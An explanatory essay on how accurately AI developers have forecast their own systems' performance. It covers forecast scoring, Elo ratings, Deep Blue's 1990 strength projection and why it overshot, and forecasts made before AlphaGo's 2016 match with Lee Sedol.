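# How Well AI Developers Predict Their Own Systems' Performance

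## What counts as a developer's forecast and how forecasts are scored

People who build an artificial intelligence (AI) system often publicly predict how well it will perform. Programmers did so before matches in chess, Go, poker and the video games StarCraft and Dota 2. Companies now do so before releasing language models, the programs trained on large amounts of text that run chatbots. Anyone can compare these predictions with the results. The comparison matters for safety because a developer relies partly on its own judgement of what a system will be able to do when it writes a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough to deploy.

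A developer forecast is a prediction about a system's future result by someone who builds the system or speaks for its builder. An outsider forecast is a prediction about the same kind of result from a source without access to the system, such as an opponent, a betting market, a survey respondent or a professional forecaster. A milestone is the public event that settles a forecast, such as a match, a published test score or a release. A rival company's chief programmer is an outsider, however much she knows about the field. A grandmaster hired by the team for trial games has access but didn't build the system, so his remarks count as developer forecasts only when he speaks for the team.

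### Forecasts, goals and advertising

Engineers often express hopes that do not count as forecasts. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, define a prediction as anything that narrows what a person who believes it expects to happen. They distinguish plans, which claim that an approach will work if someone tries it, from predictions that an outcome will arrive by some date. Their paper is better known for its finding that experts and laypeople give indistinguishable dates for human-level AI. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced that finding to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed, but their classification does not depend on it. A goal narrows expectations even less than a plan does. For example, "We want to beat the world champion within two years" can be true whether the developers win, lose or never play the match.

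Advertising is harder to separate from forecasting, and motive is a poor test because a company that forecasts a triumph usually has something to sell. A press release that names a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) and a score contains a forecast, whoever drafted it, because some result would prove it wrong. The claim that a program "will change chess forever" is not a forecast, because no result would prove it wrong. Some remarks fall in between, such as "it will give the champion a serious game", which a reader might take to mean that the program will draw or win at least once. Armstrong and Sotala recommend extracting claims in this way, but warn that the reader should look for the most reasonable checkable version, not the one easiest to refute or defend.

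A third thing that resembles a developer forecast is a system's estimate of its own chance of success. Many game-playing programs compute one as they play, including OpenAI Five, which played Dota 2. The estimate is an output of the system, and its developers may believe something quite different. *Predictable artificial intelligence* (Zhou, Casares and colleagues) likewise distinguishes self-estimates from predictions by a separate "assessor", a person or model that anticipates whether the system will succeed, if necessary without running it. Self-estimates can also be badly off. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that every language model tested overestimated its own success rate on programming tasks.

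### Four forms of forecast

The most useful form of forecast is a probability, such as "we have a 70% chance of winning." One result cannot refute it unless the probability was 0% or 100%, but a series of such forecasts can be scored.

A developer may instead predict a score, for instance that a new model will answer 90% of a test correctly. Such a forecast can be scored by its distance from the result, which can be measured in more than one way. Gneiting (2009) showed in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* that whoever requests a single-number forecast needs to either fix the scoring rule in advance or tell the forecaster which feature of their beliefs to report, such as the mean or the median. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 70% chance that the model will score 90 and a 30% chance that training will go wrong and it will score 50. The mean of these beliefs is 78 and the median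 is 90. If the penalty is the absolute error, the best answer is 90, with an expected penalty of 12, compared with 16.8 for answering 78. If the penalty is the squared error, 78 is better, with an expected penalty of 336, compared with 480 for answering 90. A critic who picks the rule after seeing the result can therefore fault a developer who answered sensibly.

A forecast date is like a predicted score with its error measured in time, and it is ambiguous in the same way. The event also needs a definition that will still make sense when the date arrives. If the event hasn't happened by then, the delay keeps growing, and the final error can't be calculated until it does. The wording of the forecast matters too, since a system that arrives in 2027 makes a forecast of "by 2029" correct but one of "in 2029" wrong.

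Verbal claims are the hardest to score because people attach different probabilities to the same words. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent recalled an American intelligence estimate of March 1951 that called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". He had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but when he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording, their figures ran from 20% to 80%. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark later surveyed 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers. He counted a phrase as having an agreed meaning if at least 70% of respondents placed it within ten points of the most common answer. "Probably" passed easily, with 90% of the analysts within ten points of their most common answer, 75%. The two verbs an engineer would most naturally use both failed: "expect" had 64% agreement around a figure of 80%, and "believe"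 had 55% around 70%. "Will" passed and was taken to mean a probability of 100%, so "we will win" is a very strong forecast if read literally. The policy officers, who read estimates but didn't write them, consistently assigned lower probabilities than the analysts did.

People also interpret probability words differently outside intelligence work. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a systematic review, found that interpretations of "very likely" averaged 84% across studies but varied widely between individuals. Wark did not ask about "confident", a word that comes up often before matches. If a developer was confident of winning, a scorer can fairly record that the developer leaned towards a win and mark the claim right or wrong. A scorer who records 80% is scoring their own guess at what the developer meant.

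### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated if her stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about 70% of the events to which she gives a 70% probability should happen. The Brier score measures accuracy more broadly. Each forecast is a number f between 0 and 1, and each outcome o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score is the average of (f − o)² over all the forecasts. Lower scores are better, 0 is perfect, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

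Here is an invented series, with an outsider who forecast the same five events.

| Event | Happened? | Developer's forecast | Penalty | Outsider's forecast | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program wins an exhibition match | Yes | 90% | 0.01 | 60% | 0.16 |
| Program wins the rematch | Yes | 80% | 0.04 | 70% | 0.09 |
| Program beats the world champion | No | 70% | 0.49 | 40% | 0.16 |
| New version passes a set test | Yes | 60% | 0.16 | 50% | 0.25 |
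| New version is on sale by June | No | 90% | 0.81 | 60% | 0.36 |
| Average | | | 0.302 | | 0.204 |

The penalty in the third row, for example, is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. The developer's five penalties add up to 1.51, for an average of 0.302, which is worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. The developer also looks overconfident, because the forecasts average 78% and only 60% of the events happened. But more than half of the total penalty comes from the missed release date. Without that row, the developer and the outsider score about the same, at 0.175 and 0.165.

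The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what she believes. If an event has a 70% chance, an honest forecast of 70% gives an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, an example that Zhou and colleagues also use. Exaggerating to 90% raises the expected penalty to 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25, which is no better than answering 50% to every question.

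Good calibration alone is little evidence of forecasting skill, because anyone can achieve it by giving a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads, as Muehlhauser (2019) pointed out in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*. Brier scores aren't comparable across different sets of questions, because some questions are easier than others. A fair comparison between developers and outsiders therefore requires both to forecast the same events at about the same time.

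### From ratings to matches

In games, a forecast often starts from an Elo rating, a number for playing strength that rises with good results and falls with bad ones. Only the difference between two ratings matters. If a player is rated d points above the opponent, then

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)).

*The US Chess Rating system* (Glickman and Doan, 2025) gives an established player's expected score as 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), where d is the player's rating lead over the opponent. A win is worth 1 point, a draw half a point and a loss nothing. With a lead of 100 points, the expected score is about 1/1.56, or 0.64. With a lead of 200 points, it is about 0.76.

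A player's expected score is the chance of winning plus half the chance of a draw, so it is higher than the chance of winning whenever draws are possible. If half of all games end in draws, a player with an expected score of 0.64 wins only 39% of games and loses 11%. That draw rate is realistic. In *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, Berg found that equally rated players above 2,500 points draw about half their games, and that equally rated chess programs draw between 46% and 84% of theirs. Berg also found that human underdogs score somewhat better against much stronger opponents than the Elo formula predicts, while weaker programs score worse. A forecaster who uses a rating from games among programs to predict a match against a person therefore cannot assume that the formula will hold.

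A match amplifies a small advantage. Take a game without draws, a chance p of winning each game and q = 1 − p of losing it, and a best-of-five match, which goes to the first side with three wins. The favourite can win 3–0, with probability p³. For a 3–1 win the single loss must fall in one of the first three games, which gives 3p³q. For 3–2 the two losses can fall in six ways among the first four games, giving 6p³q². Together:

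chance of winning the match = p³(1 + 3q + 6q²).

If p is 0.64, this comes to about 75%. If p is 0.76 it is 91%, and if p is 0.9 it is 99%.

The calculation assumes that p is known and that the games are independent. Before a public match, p is usually unknown. Suppose the developer thinks the program's win rate against this opponent is equally likely to be 90% or 38%. The average chance of winning a game is still 64%, but the chance of winning the match is now the average of 99% and 28%, also about 64%, so playing several games no longer raises the program's chance of winning. The games are not independent if the opponent discovers a weakness in the first game and exploits it in the rest, which has a similar effect. A developer who turns a per-game estimate into a very high match forecast is claiming to know p well, and that claim should be checked separately.

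### Why the record is hard to score

Muehlhauser looked for the track record of forecasts about events ten or more years away and concluded that little could be learned from it. Many forecasts were too vague to judge, forecasters seldom stated how confident they were, and there was rarely a simple baseline for comparison. Most developer forecasts come due much sooner, so the facts needed to settle them are easier to find. But they have the same problems with wording, confidence and baselines, and some of these problems are worse.

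One is selective publication. Staff can make forecasts privately and never release them, so outsiders can't count them. Suppose a laboratory privately gives each of ten events a 70% chance, and seven happen. Its forecasts are perfectly calibrated. If staff later disclose the forecasts for the seven events that happened and for one of the three that didn't, the public sees that seven of eight events happened, or 88%, and concludes that the laboratory was underconfident. If staff disclose only the forecasts for the three events that didn't happen, the laboratory looks overconfident.

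Developers also choose when to hold a match. A team can play trial games in private and wait until they go well. If it then announces a 95% chance of winning, it may be honest and well calibrated, but its record will consist of forecasts on easy questions. A long run of such correct forecasts is weak evidence of how well the team would forecast when the outcome was in doubt, or when somebody else had set the date.

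What developers say in interviews after a result is poor evidence of what they expected, so only statements recorded beforehand count as forecasts. In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) asked Israeli students to give probabilities for possible outcomes of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, and later, without warning, asked them to remember or reconstruct their answers. For events they believed had happened, about three-quarters of the students tended to report higher probabilities than they had given. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months. For events they believed had not happened, 57% tended to report lower probabilities than they had given, which chance could explain. An engineer whose program has just won has at least as much reason to misremember as these students, who had no stake in the outcome.

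Even a complete and honest record may be too short to show whether a developer's probabilities are accurate. Suppose a developer assigns a 90% probability to each of ten independent forecasts, and a sceptic suspects that such events happen 70% of the time. If each forecast succeeds with probability p, the chance of exactly k successes in ten is C(10, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(10−k), where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose which k forecasts succeed. For eight successes, C(10, 8) is 45, so the chance is 45 × 0.9⁸ × 0.1² = 19.4% if the developer is right and 45 × 0.7⁸ × 0.3² = 23.3% if the sceptic is right.

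| Successes in ten | Chance if the true rate is 90% | Chance if the true rate is 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34.9% | 2.8% |
| 9 | 38.7% | 12.1% |
| 8 | 19.4% | 23.3% |
| 7 | 5.7% | 26.7% |
| 6 or fewer | 1.3% | 35.0% |

Eight successes out of ten barely favour either figure. Ten would favour the developer's 90% over 70% by about twelve to one, and nine by only three to one. A judge who accepted the developer's figure after nine or ten successes, and rejected it otherwise, would wrongly reject a true 90% about 26% of the time and wrongly accept a true 70% about 15% of the time. Bringing both errors below 5% takes about fifty forecasts, with the judge accepting the developer's figure if at least 41 succeed. Fifty games by one program against one opponent would not be enough, because a single mistake about the program's strength would affect all fifty forecasts.

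## Chess: projecting strength from computing speed

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon told a banquet of operations researchers that he and Allen Newell expected a computer to be world chess champion within ten years, "unless the rules bar it from competition". The two had recently written a program that proved mathematical theorems, with J. C. Shaw. The chess prediction was one of four in the address, which they published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints all four. Simon and Newell offered no calculation, but pointed to the speed of research and to existing programs, including a few with "the rudiments of chess". Their reply to the mathematician Richard Bellman, *Letter to the Editor* (1958), reported that he thought the predictions incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist.

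At the end of the ten years, the best programs had barely reached the level of an average tournament player. No computer beat a reigning champion in a match until 1997, about thirty years after the predicted deadline. Simon still called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again, in an email exchange titled *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998). He and Newell were forecasting the progress of the whole field rather than of their own system, so this is only loosely a developer forecast.

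In August 1968 John McCarthy, a leading AI researcher, lost a friendly game to David Levy, the Scottish champion, and predicted that a program would be able to beat Levy within ten years. Levy offered to bet £500 that he was wrong, and McCarthy and fellow researcher Donald Michie each took half, as Levy recalls in *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982). If the odds were even, the bet made sense for them only if they put the chance above 50%. Levy won in 1978, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*, but his longer-range predictions were less accurate. In 1973, in a passage quoted in Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be*, he doubted that a program would become an International Master, the rank below grandmaster, before 2000. He thought an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction. By the summer of 1990 the chess machine Deep Thought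 had scored 86% in 14 games against international masters.

### The 1990 projection

Four graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University built Deep Thought, and three of them then joined IBM to build its successor. *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, October 1990) used simple arithmetic to forecast the new machine's playing strength.

A chess program looks ahead by listing its own possible moves, the opponent's replies to each, and so on. A move by one player is called a ply, or half-move. A typical position allows about 38 moves, so each extra ply would multiply the number of positions by 38 if the program examined them all. Programs avoid most of this work with a method called alpha-beta pruning: once the program finds a reply that makes a move worse than one it already has, it stops examining that move. Hsu and colleagues estimated that with pruning each ply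 multiplies the positions by about six. They also reported that each additional ply had added about 200 points to programs' ratings. A machine R times as fast can therefore search log R / log 6 plies deeper, and

gain in rating = 200 × log R / log 6.

Under this formula, each doubling of speed adds about 77 rating points. The team planned a speed-up of at least 1,000-fold, which would add 3.86 plies and 771 points. The article gives speeds of 750,000 positions a second for Deep Thought and about a billion for its successor. That 1,333-fold increase would add 4.02 plies and 803 points, which the article rounds to 800. Deep Thought's recent results corresponded to a rating of a little over 2600, so the new machine would play at "a 3400 level", about 500 points above the highest rating that the world champion, Garry Kasparov, had held.

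By the Elo formula, a 500-point lead means an expected score of 95%, or 5.7 points out of six games. The team's conclusion was more cautious. The projected rating of 3400 depended on the observed relation between speed and strength continuing to hold. The team believed that speed alone would make the machine a serious challenger, and that other planned improvements would enable it to win, "perhaps as soon as 1992". That phrase gives an early possible date rather than the expected one, so a scorer can't simply count the five years to 1997 as the error. The team also predicted that the machine would play its first game "some time in 1992", which is an ordinary forecast and easier to score.

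In *Oral History of Feng-Hsiung Hsu* (Spicer, 2005), Hsu traced the figure of 200 points per ply to Belle, a chess machine from Bell Labs. Its co-designer Ken Thompson had made Belle play against itself at different search depths and plotted the results. Belle searched about eight plies and was rated about 800 points below the world champion, so by that figure four more plies, or roughly a thousand times the speed, would close the gap. Hsu made this calculation with other students early in graduate school, and he recalled that none of them believed it. They thought such a machine would be a technical feat but would not beat the champion on speed alone. If Hsu remembered this correctly some twenty years later, he had once doubted an extrapolation that he went on to publish.

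The team also had a recent result that fitted the formula badly. In October 1989 an experimental version of Deep Thought with six processors played two games against Kasparov. It could search more than two million positions a second, so the formula implied it should be about 110 points stronger than the usual version. Kasparov won easily, and Hsu and colleagues called the machine's play "rather disappointing". They found defects in the software for the larger versions and went back to two processors for a game against the former champion Anatoly Karpov the following February.

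### Two matches against Kasparov

IBM called the new machine Deep Blue. The paper *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) reports that the first chips arrived in September 1995 with faults and that a revised version followed in January 1996. The full machine first played under tournament conditions that February, about four years later than planned, in a match against Kasparov. It searched 50 to 100 million positions a second and lost 4–2. For the rematch in May 1997, the team redesigned the chip and more than doubled the number of chips. Deep Blue won 3.5–2.5, averaging 126 million positions a second in its longer searches and close to 200 million in quiet positions.

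The Elo formula, run in reverse, converts a match score into a rating difference. If a player takes a share s of the points, the difference is 400 × log₁₀(s/(1 − s)). Deep Blue's 2 points out of 6 in 1996 put it about 120 points below Kasparov, and its 3.5 out of 6 in 1997 put it about 58 above him. With Kasparov rated 2,800 in 1996 and 2,820 in 1997, Deep Blue's scores correspond to ratings of roughly 2,680 and 2,880.

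The table gives every figure relative to Kasparov's rating, rounded to the nearest ten points, because these differences are safer to compare than the ratings themselves. The 1990 article implies that Kasparov's record rating was about 2900, but the usual figure was 2800. The team also took Deep Thought's rating from games under the US Chess Federation, whose scale may not match the international one.

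| | 1990 plan | 1996 match | 1997 match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions per second | about 1 billion | 50–100 million | 126–200 million |
| Lead over Kasparov by the formula at that speed | +500 | +170 to +240 | +270 to +320 |
| Lead implied by the score | | −120 | +60 |
| Shortfall due to slower hardware | | 260–330 | 180–230 |
| Shortfall due to less strength than the formula gives | | 290–360 | 210–260 |

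Slower hardware explains about half of the total shortfall in both years, which was 620 points in 1996 and 440 in 1997. The rest is error in the formula. The table understates this error because the team also improved the machine's chess knowledge, which should have raised the results above what the formula gives for speed alone.

Six games are too few to measure strength to within a hundred rating points. In the fifth game of 1996, Kasparov offered a draw, and the IBM team declined it and lost. If the team had accepted and the other games had gone the same way, Deep Blue would have been 58 rating points behind instead of 120. In the second game of 1997, Kasparov resigned in a position he could have drawn. If he had found the draw, the match would have been tied. But the formula's error is too large for such accidents to explain. At the speeds Deep Blue actually reached, the formula predicts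 a score of 9.3 to 10 points from the twelve games of the two matches, whereas Deep Blue scored 5.5.

### Why the projection was too high

The 1990 speed forecast had three parts, and all of them were optimistic. The team planned to use 1,000 chips, each searching at least three million moves a second, and assumed that together they would be at least 300 times as fast as one, or 30% of their combined capacity. In 1997 Deep Blue had 480 chips, each able to search 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. Their combined capacity was around a billion positions a second, the speed the team had planned for the whole machine, but Deep Blue averaged only 10 to 13% of that capacity.

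Chess search is hard to divide among processors because pruning depends on results from other parts of the search. In *Oral History of Murray Campbell* (Spicer, 2006), Campbell explained that a program needs a rough value for a position before dividing up the work, or it wastes a lot of time. He called designing the chip "a quite long and painful process". The chips used in the 1996 match arrived three weeks before it began, and programming errors caused crashes during play.

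The shortfall in strength has a different cause, which is that the extra depth didn't bring 200 rating points per ply against Kasparov. Deep Blue's search depth came fairly close to the plan. Hsu and colleagues had expected it to search 14 or 15 plies in most positions. In 1997 it searched every line to an average of 12.2 plies in three minutes, and Campbell and colleagues estimated that it gave up about two further plies to follow selected lines much deeper.

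One likely reason is that the figure came from experiments at shallower depths. Researchers had generally stopped at about nine plies, and the 1990 team extrapolated to 14 or 15. Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues reported in *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess* (1997) that a program searching one ply deeper than its opponent scores roughly 80%, equivalent to about 240 rating points, but that the benefit shrinks as the search deepens. Heinz later ran 17,150 games between copies of the commercial program Fritz 6 at depths from 5 to 12 plies and confirmed the diminishing returns with 95% confidence.

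The opponent probably matters too. When a program plays a copy of itself, both sides evaluate positions the same way and differ only in how far they look ahead, so depth decides more of the games. A grandmaster can steer towards positions that the program evaluates incorrectly at any depth it can reach. Kasparov told the team in 1990 that the best players could prepare to exploit a machine's particular weaknesses, and he did this himself in 1996.

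Speed also explains less than half of the improvement between the two matches. The machine gained about 180 points, of which a doubling of speed would explain 77 by the team's formula. Computer scientists Simon and Toshinori Munakata, writing in *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997), noted that doubling the speed added only a fraction of a ply, and credited most of the gain to chess knowledge. Campbell and colleagues report spending the "vast majority" of their time between the matches on the evaluation function, the part of the program that judges how good a position is. They expanded it from about 6,400 features to more than 8,000, and grandmaster Joel Benjamin played against the machine almost daily to find its weaknesses.

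The team misjudged how much strength more search would add, but it was right that the gains would continue. Campbell told Spicer that people kept expecting programs' ratings to level off, first at 2200, then at 2400 and then at 2500, and that the ratings passed each level in turn. Alsakka (2026) measured a steady gain of about 55 points per doubling of search for a small modern program across the range tested. That program played other programs and searched by a different method, so the figure can't simply replace the 77.

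### What the team said about its forecasts

Horgan interviewed the team for *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move* three weeks after the 1996 defeat. He asked why the machine had not reached the 3,200 rating that the 1990 article had predicted for 1992. Chung-Jen Tan, the team's manager, conceded that the project "did take longer than expected". Campbell said that the team had never predicted 3,200 for itself, that many readers had misinterpreted a graph in the article, and that the team had qualified the prediction carefully.

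Campbell was right that the article gives 3400, not 3200, and makes that figure conditional on the relation between speed and strength. But the sentence containing the figure is about the team's own next machine, so it is still a forecast despite his answer. If speed had stopped producing strength at the old rate, the team could fairly say that the condition had failed, but its plans to reach a billion positions a second and play the first game in 1992 did not depend on that relation.

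In the same interview Campbell said that he went into the match with "strong feelings" that Deep Blue would be as good as Kasparov, and Tan said the goal had been to play at around 2,800. They were speaking from memory, though only a few weeks later, and both levels are far below 3,400. By 1996 the team had evidently stopped relying on the formula, which would still have put Deep Blue 170 to 240 points ahead of Kasparov. By then it had better evidence from a smaller version of the machine, with 24 chips, which had played two games against each of three American grandmasters, beating one, drawing with another and losing both games to Benjamin.

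The 4–2 defeat is consistent with a forecast of equality. If two equal players draw half their games, each has about a 19% chance of scoring two points or fewer in a six-game match.

Tan was more confident before the rematch. Discover's *Deeper Blue?* quoted him as having "very high confidence that we will do very well". This forecast is nearly impossible to score, because a narrow defeat might also have counted as doing very well. Tan also told the magazine that he would not bother to make the machine faster, but the team then roughly doubled its speed.

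In Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue* (2017), Campbell said he had thought a draw was the most likely result of the 1997 match. He said this twenty years later, so it doesn't count as a forecast, and hindsight may have affected his memory, but it is less flattering than a claim to have foreseen the win. It would also be an odd forecast if he meant that a tied match was more likely than a win for either side, because two equal players who draw half their games tie a six-game match only about 23% of the time, and each wins it about 39% of the time.

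### What outsiders expected

Kasparov's own forecasts were mostly wrong. When a journalist asked him in January 1988 whether a computer would defeat a grandmaster before 2000, he answered, "No way." Ten months later Deep Thought beat the Danish grandmaster Bent Larsen in a tournament. *Mind over Machine* (Hoekenga, 2007) reports that after his easy win in 1989, Kasparov said a computer able to beat the world champion would also be able to write the best plays, and called that impossible. In 1990 he accepted that a machine searching a billion positions a second might beat most grandmasters, "But not Karpov and me!" The machine that beat him in 1997 searched a fifth to an eighth as many positions a second.

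Experts in computing were divided too. In 1984 a panel at an Association for Computing Machinery conference could not agree on whether a computer would ever beat the best human player. Campbell recalled that before the 1996 match some people predicted Kasparov would win all six games, while others predicted Deep Blue would win by a large margin. Monty Newborn, a computer scientist who organised the match, told Comeau in *On the scene with Deep Blue II* that most chess players had expected the machine to do much worse than it did.

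Opinion was less divided in 1997. Most experts expected Kasparov to score at least four points out of six, according to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997), but he scored 2.5. One commentator expected him to win every game, according to EBSCO's *Deep Blue Beats Kasparov in Chess*. Yasser Seirawan, a grandmaster who commented on the match for the audience, expected Kasparov to win easily.

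These forecasts were defensible given what outsiders knew. Kasparov had dominated the end of the 1996 match and had just scored 8.5 points out of 11 at Linares, against some of the strongest players in the world. The team had worked in secret. Schaeffer and Plaat wrote that before the rematch the public knew only that the team had remade the chip and hired Benjamin. Forecasting four points for Kasparov, his score in 1996, amounted to assuming that he and the machine had improved equally.

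Before the rematch, DeCoste (1997) wrote in *The Future of Chess-Playing Technologies* that he had "considerable doubts" that Deep Blue's reliance on raw search would be enough to beat Kasparov, because the returns from deeper search seemed to diminish at around ten plies. He was right about diminishing returns, which had also caused the 1990 formula to fail. But he knew that the team was now concentrating on chess knowledge, and he gave that too little weight.

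Newborn came closest among the outsiders. Before leaving for New York, he rated the 1996 machine at 2700 and Kasparov at around 2800, and estimated that doubling the machine's speed would add at least 60 points. That put Deep Blue 40 points behind Kasparov, for an expected score of about 2.7 out of 6, or more if the gain was larger than 60. Deep Blue scored 3.5. Newborn's method was close to the team's 1990 method, but he started from a match against Kasparov himself and projected over only one doubling of speed, where the team had projected over ten. He also assumed a smaller gain for each doubling. The 1990 formula, applied to Deep Blue's 1997 speed, gives 5.0 to 5.2 points, which is at least 1.5 too high. The experts who expected Deep Blue to score two points or fewer were at least 1.5 too low.

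After the match, Levy (1997), who had won his bet in 1978, reviewed two decades of such predictions. He asked who had been almost right and by what margin, and compared the forecasters' guesses with two extrapolations, one from positions searched per second and the other from the yearly improvement in programs' strength. He used the comparison to help judge whether Deep Blue was now stronger than Kasparov, but concluded only that it was among the world's top four players, with Kasparov, Karpov and Viswanathan Anand. Schaeffer and Plaat were similarly cautious. They thought Kasparov had played the better chess but failed to convert his chances, and that Deep Blue had yet to show it could beat the other leading grandmasters.

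## Go and StarCraft: ratings from games between programs

The Deep Blue team could forecast the rating of a machine that didn't exist yet because it had a formula for estimating playing strength from speed. Developers of programs that learn by playing have no such formula, so they train a program, measure its strength in games, and forecast from the resulting rating. For this they need suitable opponents, and DeepMind, a London company owned by Google, had too few when it was developing AlphaGo in 2015.

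DeepMind's AlphaGo plays Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. In October 2015 it beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. DeepMind gave that version an Elo rating of 3,144. A chart in *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) puts Crazy Stone, an established Go program, at about 1,900 on the same scale. By the Elo formula, a player with that lead loses about one game in 1,300, so DeepMind could no longer use games against Crazy Stone to tell whether a new version of AlphaGo was better than the last.

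### Rating a program without equals

The usual solution is to have successive versions of the program play each other. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) explains how DeepMind calculated the ratings it published that year. Several versions of AlphaGo played a tournament at five seconds a move, and a statistical program estimated the ratings that best fit the results under the Elo formula. Because game results determine only the differences between ratings, the team held four programs, including Crazy Stone and the October 2015 AlphaGo, at their ratings from an earlier tournament. The team also included the results of AlphaGo's two formal matches against humans because, it wrote, AlphaGo's ratings would otherwise be "unrealistically high due to self-play bias".

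Two short matches are a weak anchor. A 5–0 win shows who is stronger but not by how much, because the Elo formula gives an infinite lead for a perfect score. A player who wins 55% of games, a lead of only 35 points, still wins five in a row about one time in twenty. The anchor also goes out of date. Before March 2016, the only formal match against a human that DeepMind could use was the one with Fan Hui, and DeepMind had trained AlphaGo for another five months after that match.

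### Why the ratings inflate

Suppose a Go program tends to misjudge a certain corner position. Its successor trains against it, learns to steer games into that position, and wins 64% of their games, which puts it 100 rating points higher. If half of that gain comes from exploiting the corner mistake, the successor is only 50 points stronger against a human who plays the corner correctly. After ten such rounds, the latest version is rated 1,000 points above the first but is only 500 points stronger against people.

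In the worst case, none of the gain is real. For example, three strategies might beat each other in a circle, like rock, paper and scissors, with the stronger one in each pair winning 76% of games. A developer who tested each version only against the one before would record a gain of 200 points at every step. After three steps, the program would be back to its original strategy with a rating 600 points higher.

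Testing against many older versions exposes a circle like this, because the newest version will lose to some of them. It is less effective at exposing weaknesses that all the versions share. If no version can exploit a certain mistake, the mistake doesn't affect the results of games among them, however many they play, and a person may be the first opponent to find it. The same problem probably affected the chess figure of 200 points per ply.

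Training can also favour skill against a particular predecessor. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind built after the Lee Sedol match, learned entirely from games against itself. Silver and colleagues tested each new version in 400 games against the best one so far and promoted it if it won more than 55%. This test reliably removes versions that are no better than the current best, because an equally strong one would pass only about 2% of the time. But a version that has only become better at beating its predecessor can pass as easily as one that has become better at Go.

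The ratings can still predict the results of games between programs. AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185, and AlphaGo Master, an earlier version, had 4,858. That 327-point difference implies that Zero should win 87% of their games, and it won 89 out of 100. Easy wins against people do little to show whether the ratings also hold for those games. Master beat leading professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017. Its rating implies a lead of 1,258 points over a player rated 3,600, but a program with a lead of only about 510 points would win 95% of its games and have about a one in twenty chance of winning 60 in a row.

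### Forecasts for AlphaGo against Lee Sedol

DeepMind arranged a five-game match in Seoul in March 2016 between AlphaGo and Lee Sedol of South Korea, the leading player of the previous decade. Its clearest forecast is in the surviving press material from 22 February, when Google DeepMind (2016) announced the details of the match. The material includes a list of questions that reporters might ask. One of them, for the Korea Baduk Association (baduk is the Korean name for Go), begins from the premise that "Google DeepMind expects a 50:50 chance of AlphaGo defeating Lee Sedol". The document does not explain the figure or name the person who estimated it.

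Other remarks by the team suggest more confidence. In January, David Silver, the lead researcher, told a journalist that "we'll be very disappointed if we lose", though he added that humans have tricks the team could not train against (Scientific American, *Go Players React to Computer Defeat*). In February, Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said that most Go players gave AlphaGo a chance of "less than 5 percent" and did not realise how much it had improved (GeekWire). On the eve of the match he was more guarded, telling reporters that the team needed to see whether AlphaGo had "any weakness we don't know about" (Korea JoongAng Daily, *Lee still sure of beating AlphaGo*).

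Lee Sedol expected to win 5–0 or 4–1. The journalist Youkyung Lee (2016) reported in *Human champion certain he'll beat AI at ancient Chinese game* that Lee Sedol thought the program was slightly weaker than him in the October games and had not had enough time to improve, though he was much less sure about a match one or two years later. After DeepMind explained the algorithm to him, he said 5–0 was now unlikely, but he still expected to win.

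Most professionals agreed with him. After studying AlphaGo's published games against Fan Hui, they gave it a 5 to 10% chance of winning each game, according to University of Toronto's *Behind the scenes at Google DeepMind Challenge Match*. Ke Jie and Changho Lee, two of the strongest players, both predicted a win for Lee Sedol. Changhyuk Yoo, head coach of the Korean team, was more careful, saying that Lee Sedol would win easily if AlphaGo was still at its October level, but that outsiders didn't know how much it had improved. Jonathan Schaeffer, the computer scientist whose program Chinook solved draughts, would have bet on the human, but thought AlphaGo might be good enough within a year or two. Hajin Lee of the International Go Federation, who had heard more about the program than most players, gave each side a 50% chance.

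Hobbyist forecasters rated AlphaGo's chances higher than professional Go players did. In mid-February, bettors on BitBet favoured Lee, while forecasters on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, gave AlphaGo a slightly better than 50% chance of winning. By the day before the first game, the Good Judgment Open figure was 65%, and the figure on Metaculus, a similar site, was 64%.

One exception on Good Judgment Open was a user with the title "superforecaster", given to people with outstanding forecasting records. He first gave AlphaGo a 10% chance of winning, then 5%. He pointed out that chess programs had taken nine years to go from beating an International Master to beating Kasparov, and that a Korean-born professional who had analysed the October games saw weaknesses typical of Go programs. Another user replied that DeepMind would not have scheduled the match so soon, or offered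 a $1 million prize, if AlphaGo's chances were so poor. The argument from the date was good, but the one from the prize was weaker because DeepMind had promised to give the money to charity if AlphaGo won, and so would pay either way.

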